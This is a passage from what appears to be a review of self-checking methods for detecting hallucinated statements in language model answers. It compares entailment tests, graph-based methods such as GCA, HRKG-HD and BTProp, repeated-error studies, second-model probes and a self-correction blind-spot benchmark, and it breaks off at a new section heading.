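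Gupta and colleagues compared ConFactCheck with SelfCheckGPT on three sets of short questions and on the GPT-3 biographies, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. ConFactCheck did better in three of the eight comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. It did worse with both models on the biographies, the only long texts, with an AUC-PR of 0.86 against SelfCheckGPT's 0.92 for one model and 0.85 against 0.90 for the other.

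Its main advantage is speed. On one set of short questions, it took 9.5 seconds per answer with Llama 3.1, compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT, because it needed an average of only 3.8 model calls per answer, including one to the judge. This advantage may not carry over to long biographies, which contain many more names and dates.

In one of the paper's own experiments, picking random words instead of named entities as the key facts changed AUC-PR by no more than 0.02 in either direction. Using token probabilities had a larger effect, raising the score from 0.56 to 0.66 in one case. The result may therefore depend less on finding the important facts than on measuring the model's general confidence in the text.

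Gupta and colleagues also describe an answer that correctly names the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but says it was built in 1952, when construction lasted from 1871 to 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the answer, and this counted as a false alarm in the test because the answer's label depended only on the building's name. For a long answer, where every statement matters, the flag would be correct.

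A more basic problem is that many true statements don't have a question with only one right answer, unless the question includes the statement itself. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model asked "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" could answer "comedian" one time and "writer" the next, and be right both times. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of right answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but it includes the claim being tested, so the model no longer has to recall anything.

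The full sentence, which lists all five professions, is easier to check this way because the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. Splitting an answer into the smallest possible statements therefore makes this kind of check harder, even though it makes a statement easier to judge in other ways. Looking for contradictions avoids some of the difficulty, since "comedian" and "writer" do not contradict each other.

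### A comparison with five models

These studies used different models, data and measures, so their numbers don't show which method is best. Bouchard and colleagues tested the main approaches in one study. Five models from 2024 and 2025 each answered 500 requests for biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, the model wrote one answer to check and ten sampled answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into statements and labeled each one using Wikipedia. GPT-4o relabeled a sample of the statements, and its labels matched Gemini's in 89% to 92% of cases.

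The simplest method is an entailment test. A small classifier estimates the probability pⱼ that sampled answer j entails the statement, and the average over m sampled answers gives a confidence score:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) ÷ m

Subtracting this from 1 gives a hallucination score. The researchers compared it with five measures of a statement's position in a graph like that of Jiang and colleagues, and with question-based scores, which measured how well the model's answers agreed when it was asked a question about each statement six times. The table gives the AUROC for single statements. For the graph and question-based methods, each row shows only the best version of each.

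| Test set and model | Entailment | Graph | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 |
| Biographies, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 |
| Biographies, GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 |
| Biographies, GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 |
| Biographies, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 |
| Science and geography, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 |
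| Science and geography, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 |
| Science and geography, GPT-4o mini | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 |
| Science and geography, GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 |
| Science and geography, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 |

The best AUROC in each row is between 0.67 and 0.80, and the entailment test is the best or within 0.01 of it. The graph column has a slight advantage because it shows the best of five measures in each row. Closeness gained more in the study by Jiang and colleagues, perhaps because they compared it with a simple count. The entailment test averages probabilities, so it produces few ties for a graph to break.

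Question-based scores were far weaker. Asking the model to state its confidence in each statement did about as well on the biographies and better on the other set, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.69 overall. The entailment test did worse on whole sentences than on single statements, and no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.716 on sentences. But on the biographies, question-based scores did better on whole sentences for all five models, as the Katherine Ryan example suggests.

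All methods did worse on science and geography, although the researchers chose the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles. This may be because the errors that remain on familiar topics are more often ones the model repeats when asked again. The labels for these topics could also be less reliable, since a statement can be true without appearing in the article.

The comparison also suggests that sampled answers that don't mention a statement should count against it. The entailment test treats omissions this way, as does FactSelfCheck. A version that counted only contradictions did worse for all five models on both test sets, and its AUROC on biographies was between 0.63 and 0.73, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for entailment. If an answer about gliclazide invents a 1991 trial in Lyon, other answers would probably omit the trial rather than deny it. Counting omissions catches such inventions,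 but it also raises some false alarms about true details that rarely come up.

### How many more answers does it take?

A few sampled answers are enough. Going from one to three raised the AUROC of the entailment test by about 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. *SelfCheckGPT* had already found that each additional answer helps less, and Sawczyn and colleagues found that performance on the biographies levelled off after about five.

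The methods differ much more in cost. For an answer with 25 statements and ten sampled answers, the formulas of Bouchard and colleagues give these totals:

| Method | Additional texts the model has to generate | Comparisons by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 11 | 250 |
| Graph | 31 | about 750 |
| Questions, one per statement | 176 | 125 |

The weakest method needs by far the most generated texts, although each reply is short. With five sampled answers, the entailment test would need only six additional texts. The model can also generate the sampled answers in parallel, because none depends on another.

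### Scores that rank statements but aren't probabilities

A confidence score of 0.8 is easiest to use if 80% of the statements with that score are true. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the share of statements that are true. Few of the methods had an error below 0.1. On biographies, the error was between 0.10 and 0.15 for the entailment test and between 0.09 and 0.21 for closeness.

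Three other graph measures had calibration errors between 0.59 and 0.78. One is PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Its scores add up to 1 across the graph, so with dozens of statements, each gets a tiny score however reliable it is. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the statements were true and PageRank's calibration error was 0.71, about what you would get by scoring every statement near zero. PageRank still ranked the statements fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77.

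Choosing a threshold for flagging statements therefore requires labeled examples. Bouchard and colleagues report that a threshold chosen on one test set works nearly as well on the other if the method stays the same. For Llama 4 and the entailment test, F1 on the biographies was 0.840 with a threshold chosen on biographies and 0.812 with one chosen on science and geography.

But judging by their size, these F1 scores probably measure how well the check finds true statements, not false ones. Since 68.6% of the statements were true, accepting all of them would give an F1 of 0.81. The borrowed threshold did no better, so its score is little evidence of whether it would catch errors in a new subject.

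### Combining statement scores into one for the answer

Bouchard and colleagues also tried to predict what share of an answer's statements is correct. Averaging the statement scores worked best overall. On biographies, the correlation between the average entailment-test score and the actual share was between 0.56 and 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. On science and geography, the best method for each model reached only 0.37 to 0.62.

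The geometric mean, which a single low score pulls down more strongly, and an average that weights scores by their rank did better than the simple average in roughly a fifth of the cases. Using only the lowest confidence score in the answer was clearly worse and reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

The lowest confidence corresponds to the highest hallucination score, which SelfElicit uses for whole answers and which worked best for sentences in FactSelfCheck. The results don't conflict, because the methods predict different things. One very doubtful statement is of little use for estimating the share of errors in an answer with 25 statements, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether the answer contains any error at all. Bouchard and colleagues therefore suggest that the minimum may be preferable where the risks are high.

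## Does the graph help, or only the splitting into statements?

Bouchard and colleagues tested measures based on a graph that links each statement to the sampled answers that support it. Other methods build a graph of the facts themselves. They split a text into small pieces that a model can judge one at a time, and record how the pieces connect. If such a method beats one that judges the whole text at once, the splitting alone could be the reason.

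A fair test would give the same model the same content as running text, as a plain list of statements, and as a graph. The difference between the text and list results would measure the effect of splitting, and that between the list and graph results the effect of structure. Each format should also get the same number of model calls, because averaging several replies reduces random error whatever the format. A graph with scrambled links would be a useful control, because if it worked as well as the real graph, the links would be adding nothing. The main studies of graph-based self-checks each run only part of this test.

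### Triples without connections

*Lie to Me* (Kale and Alfeo, 2025) compared three self-checks with and without what it calls knowledge graphs, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In self-confidence, the model rates a sentence's accuracy from 0 to 1. In self-questioning, it writes a question about the sentence, answers it, and rates how well the answer agrees with the sentence. The third check is a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares the sentence with 20 sampled answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

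In the graph versions, the model converts the sentence into triples and scores each one separately. The sentence's score is the average of the triple scores.

One test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers to short factual questions from SimpleQA. The other had 501 sentences from biographies, and the researchers had inserted errors into 241 of them under an expert's supervision. The table shows the results on the biographies.

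| Method and model | Accuracy, whole sentence | Accuracy, triples | AUC-PR, whole sentence | AUC-PR, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence, GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Self-confidence, Gemini | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Self-questioning, GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Self-questioning, Gemini | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Sampled answers, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
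| Sampled answers, Gemini | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Accuracy also rose in all four comparisons on SimpleQA, by 0.01 to 0.07. So the triples help, but the links between them can't be the reason, because the method never uses those links in scoring. It builds a separate graph for each sentence and averages the scores.

Kale and Alfeo did not test a plain list of statements, so their results can't separate the effect of splitting from that of the triple format. Other differences could also account for part of the gain. The model's ratings were fairly random (a temperature of 1.0), so an average over several triples is steadier than a single rating of the whole sentence. In self-questioning, the formula for whole sentences gives only 0 or 1, while the formula for triples can also give values in between, which makes it easier to rank sentences. With sampled answers, the original version compares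 one sentence with a whole text, while the graph version compares each triple with the most similar triple. Bouchard and colleagues describe the same kind of matching without triples, using plain statements and sentences.

The accuracies are also best cases, since the researchers chose, for each method, the threshold that gave the highest score on the test data. AUC-PR doesn't depend on a threshold, and for the strongest method, self-confidence with GPT-4o, it rose by only 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04 on each score. On SimpleQA, all eight F1 scores are between 0.49 and 0.63, below the 0.67 that flagging every answer in a balanced set would give.

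### Two true facts and a false link

There is good reason to think the connections between statements matter. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity." It yields the triples (Einstein, proposal, theory of relativity) and (Einstein, receive, Nobel Prize). Both triples are true, but the sentence is false, because Einstein received the prize mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. A check that scores the two triples separately and averages the results would probably accept the sentence.

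GCA builds a graph for the answer and for each of ten sampled answers. A graph neural network then updates each entity's embedding using those of its neighbors (message passing). GCA matches triples from the answer with sampled triples that have the same subject and a similar relation, then compares the updated embeddings of their objects. An answer triple's score rises if the objects are similar, but falls if a sampled triple with a different subject or relation has a similar object.

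Many facts appear in the original answer but not in the sampled ones, so GCA also tests each triple by removing parts of it, a method called reverse verification. The model has to answer a question by naming the subject, fill in the missing relation, and pick the true triple from a list with different objects. The final score is a weighted sum of the results of these three tests and the graph comparison.

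On 300 ChatGPT articles, GCA reached an F1 of 55.4% for whole articles, compared with 52.3% for the best competitor. Without the graph comparison, it reached 54.0%. Without the question about the subject, it fell to 36.4%, so asking the model again helped much more than comparing graphs. Keeping the comparison but removing the message passing gave 52.8%, lower than the score with no comparison at all.

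The other test sets provide little evidence about the method. In the GPT-3 biographies, only 12 of 238 are free of errors. Flagging every biography as containing errors would give an F1 of 97% and an accuracy of 95%, above GCA's 90.7% and 83.2%. Fang and colleagues therefore also used a subset of 60 biographies, where GCA classified 51 correctly and a version of SelfCheckGPT classified 50. They report a significant improvement over the best competitor across the three sets (p = 0.049). However, a test on only three differences, one per set, gives exactly this value, and the subset overlaps with the full set.

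They also built a test set for errors like the one about Einstein, which make up about 10.5% of the errors in their data. GCA was 86.3% accurate on this set, compared with 68.2% for the best competitor. But the set contains only faulty texts, so a check that flags everything would score 100%.

Sawczyn and colleagues declined to compare their method with GCA because, they say, Fang and colleagues tuned six of GCA's settings directly on the test data. The six are presumably the four weights in the final score and the two thresholds used to compare triples. Such settings can fit chance features of the test set, so the scores may be too high. Fang and colleagues also chose the decision thresholds that maximized the final scores on each set. They did the same for competitors that needed a threshold, but a method with more adjustable settings has more opportunities to benefit from tuning.

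### HRKG-HD and the LHD benchmark

Li and colleagues make the strongest case for the graph. They extended GCA into a method called HRKG-HD, which uses triples with qualifiers. Each fact gets its own point in the graph, linked to its subject, its object and the value of every qualifier, so facts that share any of these are connected. For example, "Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" would connect to any other fact in the answer dated 1903, even one several paragraphs away.

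To match, two facts need similar relations as well as the same subject and a shared type of qualifier. For matching facts, the consistency score is

C = S(o, o′) + average of S(v, v′) over the shared qualifiers

where S is the similarity of two embeddings, o and o′ are the objects, and v and v′ are the qualifier values. Facts without a match go to reverse verification. This includes every fact that has no qualifiers, such as "gliclazide is a tablet", because it can't share a type of qualifier with anything.

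Li and colleagues built the LHD benchmark to test this. It contains articles on 300 subjects, averaging 644 tokens. They prompted the model to write at least 512 tokens and to include chains of related facts that run across paragraphs. People then labeled each sentence. HRKG-HD reached a sentence-level F1 of 72.4% on LHD, compared with 66.2% for GCA, and also beat GCA on the five other test sets.

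The researchers then grouped errors by how many steps in the graph separate a false fact from the facts relevant to it. For errors with no such dependency, HRKG-HD and GCA both scored 62.0%. At a distance of one or two steps, HRKG-HD scored 67.1% and GCA 65.8%. At three or more steps, HRKG-HD scored 77.5% and GCA 67.2%, while no other method exceeded 55.8%. This fits the idea that connections help to find errors that depend on distant parts of a text.

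However, these distances come from HRKG-HD's own kind of graph. An error counts as distant only if the extractor found the intermediate facts and linked them, so the group of distant errors may over-represent cases where extraction worked well. Distance labels from people who had not seen the graph would be a better test.

The scores are also hard to interpret because they don't seem to match the published statistics, in which 91% of the sentences are false. At that rate, flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 95%, and HRKG-HD's reported accuracy of 74.3% would imply an F1 of at least 84% for finding false sentences, but its F1 is 72.4%. The method flags an article if it flags any sentence in it, so it should flag almost every article, but its accuracy for articles is only 68.0%. The test may have used a different mix of sentences from the one in the statistics.

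Li and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method.

| Version | F1 on LHD sentences |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.4% |
| No reverse verification | 63.8% |
| No separate points for facts | 62.9% |
| No qualifiers | 58.2% |
| Simpler graph network that ignores types of links | 51.5% |

Removing qualifiers causes a large loss, but a qualifier is part of a single fact and doesn't need a graph. If an extractor records "reason: theory of relativity" with Einstein's prize and a sampled answer gives "reason: photoelectric effect", the formula compares the two reasons directly. The plain statement "Einstein received the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity" contains the same information. So this result shows that splitting should not separate a fact from its details, whether the facts are stored in a graph or a plain list.

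None of these versions removes message passing entirely. A version that compared the original embeddings of the facts would show whether the links add anything.

### What can an untrained graph network contribute?

A graph network normally learns from labeled examples which neighbors matter and how to combine them. Li and colleagues leave the one in HRKG-HD untrained, with its initial weights. It can still mix each point's embedding with those of its neighbors, so two facts with similar surroundings end up with similar embeddings.

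A simplified version of the Einstein example shows what this can and can't do. Suppose one answer yields the triples (Einstein, received, Nobel Prize) and (Einstein, proposed, relativity). Let N, E and R be unrelated embeddings of equal length for the prize, Einstein and relativity. In each round, every point adds its neighbors' embeddings to its own. After two rounds, the embedding for the prize is

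2N + 2E + R

If a sampled answer mentions the photoelectric effect instead of relativity, the result is 2N + 2E + P. Before message passing, the similarity of the two vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) was 1. Afterwards it is 8/9, or 0.89, because their surroundings in the graph differ.

But the network would produce the same 0.89 if the sampled answer said that Einstein played the violin. That difference is harmless, and only training could make the network treat it differently. The network would also give a similarity of 1 if the sampled answer correctly said that Einstein proposed relativity and received the Nobel Prize, without saying that he received the prize for relativity. That sentence yields the same two triples as the answer being checked, so the false link between relativity and the prize is lost before the network runs.

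Message passing adds neighboring points in the graph together, which makes them more alike whether or not it helps to find errors. Researchers sometimes present this increase in similarity as evidence that the graph helps. Fang and colleagues found that message passing raised the average similarity between points from 0.305 to 0.486 on the ChatGPT articles, and they conclude that it integrates context.

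The largest drop in the table above, 21 points, is puzzling because it comes from replacing one untrained network with another. Separate random weights for each type of link may help by keeping information about, say, years apart from information about places. But this seems too small a change to explain such a large drop, and repeating the test with several sets of random weights would show whether the drop is stable.

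### When a link changes the verdict

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, use links in a more direct way. Their method, BTProp, starts from one statement and has the model generate related statements, which form a tree. It works as follows:

1. The model tries to split the statement into parts.
2. If it can't, it writes either premises that would support or contradict the statement, or corrected versions based on five sampled answers to a question about it.
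3. A small classifier labels each link as equivalence, entailment in one direction, or contradiction. The program discards statements with no logical relation to the one above them.
4. The program takes the model's confidence in each statement from the probabilities of "True" and "False".
5. It combines all the confidences to estimate the probability that the original statement is true.

In one example, the model was 90% confident in the false claim that water can freeze at −40°C on top of Mount Everest. It then wrote that lower pressure can reduce the boiling point of water, not the freezing point, and it was also confident in that. Because the statements contradict each other, the program could reject the first.

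The method doesn't take the model's confidence at face value. Using 120 labeled biographies, Hou and colleagues measured how often each level of confidence occurs with true and false sentences. Confidence of 0.9 or more occurred for 65% of the true sentences and 32% of the false ones. If both are equally likely at the start, a statement with a confidence of 0.95 is true with probability

0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.32) = 0.67

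Now suppose this statement is "Patients can take gliclazide with or without food", and that the model also has a confidence of 0.95 in "Patients should take gliclazide with food". The two contradict each other. If the first is true, the second must be false, and if the first is false, BTProp treats the second as equally likely to be true or false. The weights for the two cases are

first statement true: 0.65 × 0.32 = 0.208
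first statement false: 0.32 × (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32) = 0.155

so the probability of the first statement falls to 0.208 ÷ (0.208 + 0.155), or 0.57. If the model's confidence in the second statement were only 0.1, the probability would rise to 0.74. Without the link it would stay at 0.67. Here the connection itself changes the result, which is not the case in the method of Kale and Alfeo.

If the program starts from the second statement instead, that statement also gets 0.57, although the two can't both be true. BTProp lowers both scores, but it can't show which statement is more likely to be true when the model is equally confident in each.

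Hou and colleagues report that their method, BTProp, improves on the best earlier methods by 3% to 9% on two test sets, FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT. But in their main results, its lead over the best competitor ranges from zero to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the measure. With GPT-3.5, AUROC rose from 0.774 to 0.791 on the first set and from 0.760 to 0.794 on the second. On the GPT-3 biographies, SelfCheckGPT did better than BTProp (0.826 against 0.807).

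The gain on FactCheckGPT can't come from splitting, because each statement in that dataset already contains a single fact and BTProp skipped that step. On FELM-Science, the researchers also separately tested each way of generating statements, using GPT-3.5.

| Version | AUROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly, without a tree | 0.755 | 0.372 |
| Splitting only | 0.679 | 0.312 |
| Premises only | 0.702 | 0.307 |
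| Corrections only | 0.774 | 0.475 |
| All three | 0.791 | 0.523 |

Splitting alone did worse than asking about the unsplit text, possibly because the tree treats the model's confidence in a statement and in its parts as separate evidence. If the model's confidence is 0.95 in a statement and in both of its parts, the probability rises from 0.67 to 0.83. But a model that holds a false belief will probably be confident in both the whole statement and the part that contains the error, so the tree counts the same mistake twice.

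Corrections contributed the most, and like sampling methods, they involve asking the model again. The program gives every corrected statement a confidence of 1 without checking it. One correction in the Everest example puts the freezing point at −2°C, which is also wrong. This correction happens to count against a false claim, but a wrong correction would count just as heavily against a true one.

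BTProp's results don't fully isolate the effect of the logical links either. Testing that would require a version that keeps all the generated statements but averages their confidences without using the links. BTProp is also slow because the number of statements grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, and Hou and colleagues stopped at a depth of two.

### Contradictions that a graph can't express

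A graph can only reveal a contradiction that remains after statements are converted into triples. "Gliclazide may cause nausea" and "Gliclazide always causes nausea" can both become (gliclazide, causes, nausea), which hides the disagreement. Dropping a condition can have the same effect.

Qualifiers could record such conditions, and HRKG-HD prompts the model to extract details like time, place, purpose and method. But the consistency score compares two facts only on the qualifier types they share. If one answer gives a year and a condition and the other gives only a year, the program compares the years and ignores the condition.

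Sawczyn and colleagues' fixed vocabulary for sampled answers causes another kind of loss. If the original answer contains only the claim that gliclazide "suits" a group of patients, the vocabulary may have no relation for a warning in a sampled answer that the same patients should avoid it. The warning can then appear only as a missing fact, which looks the same as a sampled answer that omits those patients.

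BTProp keeps its statements as ordinary sentences, which preserves hedges and conditions, but it evaluates most links between statements one pair at a time. It could therefore miss a contradiction that appears only when three statements are combined, as in the earlier example of the 30 mg tablets.

Often the graph also contains nothing to compare a fact with. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a consistency check on facts they had selected from an existing knowledge graph to answer questions. The check tests whether a fact conflicts with what the other facts imply about the same two entities. This works only if a second path connects those entities, for example when one fact links two people as siblings and other facts imply that one is the other's parent.

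The check caught 83% to 100% of the contradictions that the researchers inserted, most of which they had designed to have a second path. In the small sets of facts selected for two collections of human-written questions, only 2.5% of the facts between named entities had a second path, though facts in larger sets often did. The facts came from a database, so the share could be different in a model's own answers. But the invented Lyon trial also lacks a second path, because nothing else in the answer connects Lyon with gliclazide.

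### Weighing the evidence

Some comparisons hold the content roughly constant and change only the structure, and their results are mixed. On biographies, Sawczyn and colleagues did slightly better with the text of the sampled answers than with graphs of them, and the graph measures that Bouchard and colleagues tested had almost no advantage over a simple entailment test. Liu and colleagues got better results from retrieving reflections than from showing the whole graph. This suggests that links are useful for finding relevant context, but the shorter prompt might have helped by itself.

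The case for splitting is stronger than the case for graphs, provided that each statement keeps its conditions and details. BTProp gives the best reason to think that links between statements help further, because it uses them to revise a verdict and improved results on statements that needed no splitting. But its gains are modest and depend partly on asking the model again. HRKG-HD's lead on distant errors is less convincing because the groups used to measure it depend on HRKG-HD's own graph, and the scores are inconsistent with the published statistics.

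Another team could run the missing comparison without much work, because Kale and Alfeo have published their code and their 501 biography sentences. The team would repeat the test with a plain list of statements in place of the triples. If the list also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.79 to 0.85, the triple format would have contributed nothing to that gain.

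## Why does a model miss its own false statements?

The same model judges the statements in its answer no matter how a method extracts and links them, and it may accept a false one as true. Whether a different check would catch the error depends on why the model made it.

### A slip, a guess and a false belief

Sometimes a model has learned a fact but fails to use it. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether any US senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. In a new session, they asked whether Hale had studied at Pennsylvania, and GPT-4 correctly answered that he went to Bowdoin.

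If the model never learned the fact, it may guess differently each time it is asked. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked small models each question three times. One question was who composed "The Mission". The answers were "various", James Horner and The Doors, but the correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

A model can also hold a stable false belief, meaning that it repeats the same false answer and, when asked, says that the answer is true. In the most likely example from the same study, the model answered all three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, but he is a footballer.

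| Check | Slip (Hale) | Varying guess (composer) | Stable false belief (Noto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the statement in a new session | Often catches it | Often catches it | Misses it |
| Comparing sampled answers | Unreliable | Usually catches it | Misses it |
| Looking for contradictions within the answer | Only if another statement conflicts with it | Only if another statement conflicts with it | Unlikely to catch it |
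| Consulting an outside source | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it |

Sampling several answers and comparing them is an unreliable way to catch slips, because the same question can cause the same slip again. When Zhang and colleagues added randomness to the answers, ChatGPT and GPT-4 made about as many errors as before. If the question is whether any senator ever met certain criteria, a new answer might name a different senator, but it would probably still begin with the wrong "yes".

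None of these self-comparisons can detect a stable false belief, because they depend on finding a difference between two of the model's outputs. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two claims, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If a model accepts both, a program can detect without doing any arithmetic that one must be wrong, but a model that accepts only the second is wrong and still perfectly consistent. Similarly, a model with the false belief that Noto plays baseball will repeat it in sampled answers, accept it when asked and write reflections that agree with it, so more samples only make the error look more reliable. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) therefore recommends outside evidence as the most direct check on such errors.

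But a model can repeat an answer without believing it this firmly. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. A model at that stage might name the wrong cure every time and still reject it when asked directly whether it is correct.

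Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on changed versions of the facts. The models switched to the new answers but often accepted both the old and the new ones as correct. Such a model could therefore accept an outdated statement during a self-check, even though it would no longer write that statement.

### Errors that return in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common repeated errors are. They had a model answer a question once without randomness, giving r, and 15 times with randomness, giving r₁ to r₁₅. The answer r is a self-consistent error if it is false and

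r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ r₁₅ ≡ r

where ≡ means that each answer entails the other. If even one sampled answer differs in meaning, the error counts as inconsistent.

In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. For example, if a small model makes 300 errors and a larger one makes 120, and each total includes 50 self-consistent errors, sampling could expose at most 83% of the small model's errors and at most 58% of the larger model's.

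Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on each type of error, using equal numbers of each type and the same number of correct answers. The first uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second, P(True), prompts the model to say whether its answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The fourth is a probe, a small network trained to recognize errors from the model's internal states. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two sets of questions. For these results, each probe was trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

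| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC falls below 0.5 largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. The samples for every such error agree perfectly, while those for some correct answers do not, so the errors look more reliable than the correct answers. Darshan and colleagues also sorted errors by how well the answers agreed, which created the same problem, so they repeated their test with measures of how much the wording and meaning of the full responses varied. Repeated errors were still harder to detect, with an AUROC 0.08 to 0.29 lower than for errors that varied.

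P(True) detects self-consistent errors better than sampling does, which fits the finding that models can sometimes recognize a fact they fail to produce. Its AUROC of 0.66 is still weak, even though the answers were short, and direct self-evaluation does worse on long answers.

### What a second model adds

The last row of the table shows the benefit of using a second model. Tan and colleagues gave the second model the first model's answer, trained a probe on its internal states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. They expected this to help because different models often make different errors consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

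Some of the improvement may come from using a stronger model, not just a different one. On self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the best result was 0.869, which came from giving the original model no weight.

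Gorbett and colleagues show why difference alone may not help much. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Together they miss 9.8% of false claims. Replacing the second model with a less similar one, so that ρ falls to 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Replacing it instead with one that accepts only 10% of false claims, with ρ still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.3%.

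In experiments with 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another method of reading the models' internal states.

Models also share many specific mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The 87% is compatible with the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues, because the 87% covers only models that were wrong, and multiple-choice questions have few wrong options. Shared mistakes make agreement between two models weaker evidence than it may seem.

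### The same error in two places

A model can also miss an error because of where the error appears. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted a wrong answer into either the model's own reply or the user's message and kept everything else the same. In one example, the inserted answer to 1 + 1 was 3. The model pointed out that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the error was in its own reply.

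Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and calculates it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 42.7% when the error was in its own reply and 99.7% when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot on these questions is therefore 1 − 0.427 ÷ 0.997, or 57%. The test also includes school math problems with inserted mistakes and harder problems with mistakes that models actually made.

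| Model | Simple questions | School math | Harder math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2% | 32.8% | 34.4% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 62.9% | 78.9% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 97.1% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 68.9% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained further on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 11.3% | −3.1% | −5.0% | 1.1% |

The average for 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning was 64.5%. A negative number means the model corrected errors in its own reply slightly more often than errors in the user's message.

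Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Accuracy on the school math problems rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% that models reached when the error came from the user. So the models could often solve the problem but did not start checking unless prompted. But every reply in this test contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

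Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the usual collections of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words like "wait" or "however" that introduce a correction. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

These percentages come from inserted errors, mostly in math, so they are weak evidence of how many factual errors a model could catch. Tsui therefore also took factual errors that two small models had made and left uncorrected in their own replies, and put them in the user's message. Qwen2.5-7B then corrected 5.3% of its 76 errors, and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of its 130. Moving the errors helped, but the models still left about nine in ten uncorrected. They may not have known the right answer, or may have known it and still not objected.

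### Showing a statement in a fresh context

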